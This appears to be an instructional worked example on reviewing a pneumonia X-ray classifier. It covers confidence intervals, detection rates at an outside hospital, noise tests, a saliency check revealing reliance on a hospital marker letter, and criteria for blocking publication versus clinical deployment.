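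When the methods are tuned equally, the new one leads by an average of 0.8 points across repeated runs on the following year's X-rays. If the models again disagree on 6% of images and seeds vary as before, the standard error is about 1.05 points and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.9 points. The data therefore no longer support the claim of an improvement, but they do not refute it, because a test of this size would detect a true lead of 2 points only about half the time. The finished classifier labels 546 of the 600 X-rays correctly (91%) and detects 180 of 200 pneumonia cases.

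At the outside hospital, the classifier detects 84 of 120 pneumonia cases, or 70%, with an interval from 62% to 78%. It correctly clears 972 of the 1,080 other patients. Its accuracy of 88% looks close to the original score, but a program that labelled every patient "no pneumonia" would reach 90%. The paper therefore has to report the detection rate as well.

**Corruption tests.** A radiologist reads 40 X-rays of pneumonia at each of five noise levels and can still make the diagnosis at the first four, so the reviewer discards the fifth. The classifier's error rate is 9% on unaltered images and rises from 10% to 20% over the four remaining levels.

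To check its saliency method, the team first trains ten copies of the classifier on images with a planted marker, and the method highlights the marker in nine of them. On the finished classifier, the method highlights a letter in the corner of the image. The team tests whether the classifier relies on this letter by swapping the letters between the two home hospitals on 300 X-rays. The classifier's answer changes on 36 of them, compared with six when the team swaps random patches of the same size.

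Ten copies of the classifier trained with the letters covered detect an average of 78% of cases at the outside hospital. This is encouraging, but the team has now used that hospital's images to judge the repair, so it needs data from a fourth hospital to test the repaired classifier fairly.

The original claim must be narrowed to something like this: "On adult X-rays from the following year at the two hospitals that supplied its training data, the classifier was 91% accurate (95% interval 89% to 93%). We found no reliable advantage over an equally tuned older model. At a third hospital, it detected 70% of pneumonia cases. Its output depends partly on markers in the image, and it makes more errors on noisy images. It is not ready for clinical use."

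| Finding | Publication | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The lead over the older model may be chance | Blocked until the team withdraws the claim | No obstacle by itself |
| Detection falls to 70% at the outside hospital | Disclose | Blocked at that hospital, and unproven at others |
| The output depends on a letter in the corner | Disclose, and withdraw any claim that the classifier relies only on signs of disease | Blocked everywhere, since any hospital may change its markers |
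| Errors double under heavy noise | Disclose | Blocked for machines that produce such images |
| Nine patients were in both sets, with little effect | Correct and disclose | No obstacle |
| A rerun differs by one image because of rounding | Disclose | No obstacle |

A reviewer should block publication when a fault makes the main claim false or impossible to check. If removing the nine patients had cut the score to 80%, the paper could not have appeared with its original result. The same applies if the team refuses to share its code and gives nobody else a way to inspect it. A poor result at an outside hospital should not block publication, because other researchers need to know about it and rejecting such papers would discourage authors from running the test.

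Deployment needs a stricter rule, because disclosure in a paper does not protect patients. Before a hospital uses the repaired classifier, the team should show that swapping markers no longer changes its answers and that it detects enough cases at the fourth hospital. The hospital should then run it on its own patients, without using its answers in their care, to check that it meets a minimum detection rate the hospital's doctors set in advance.
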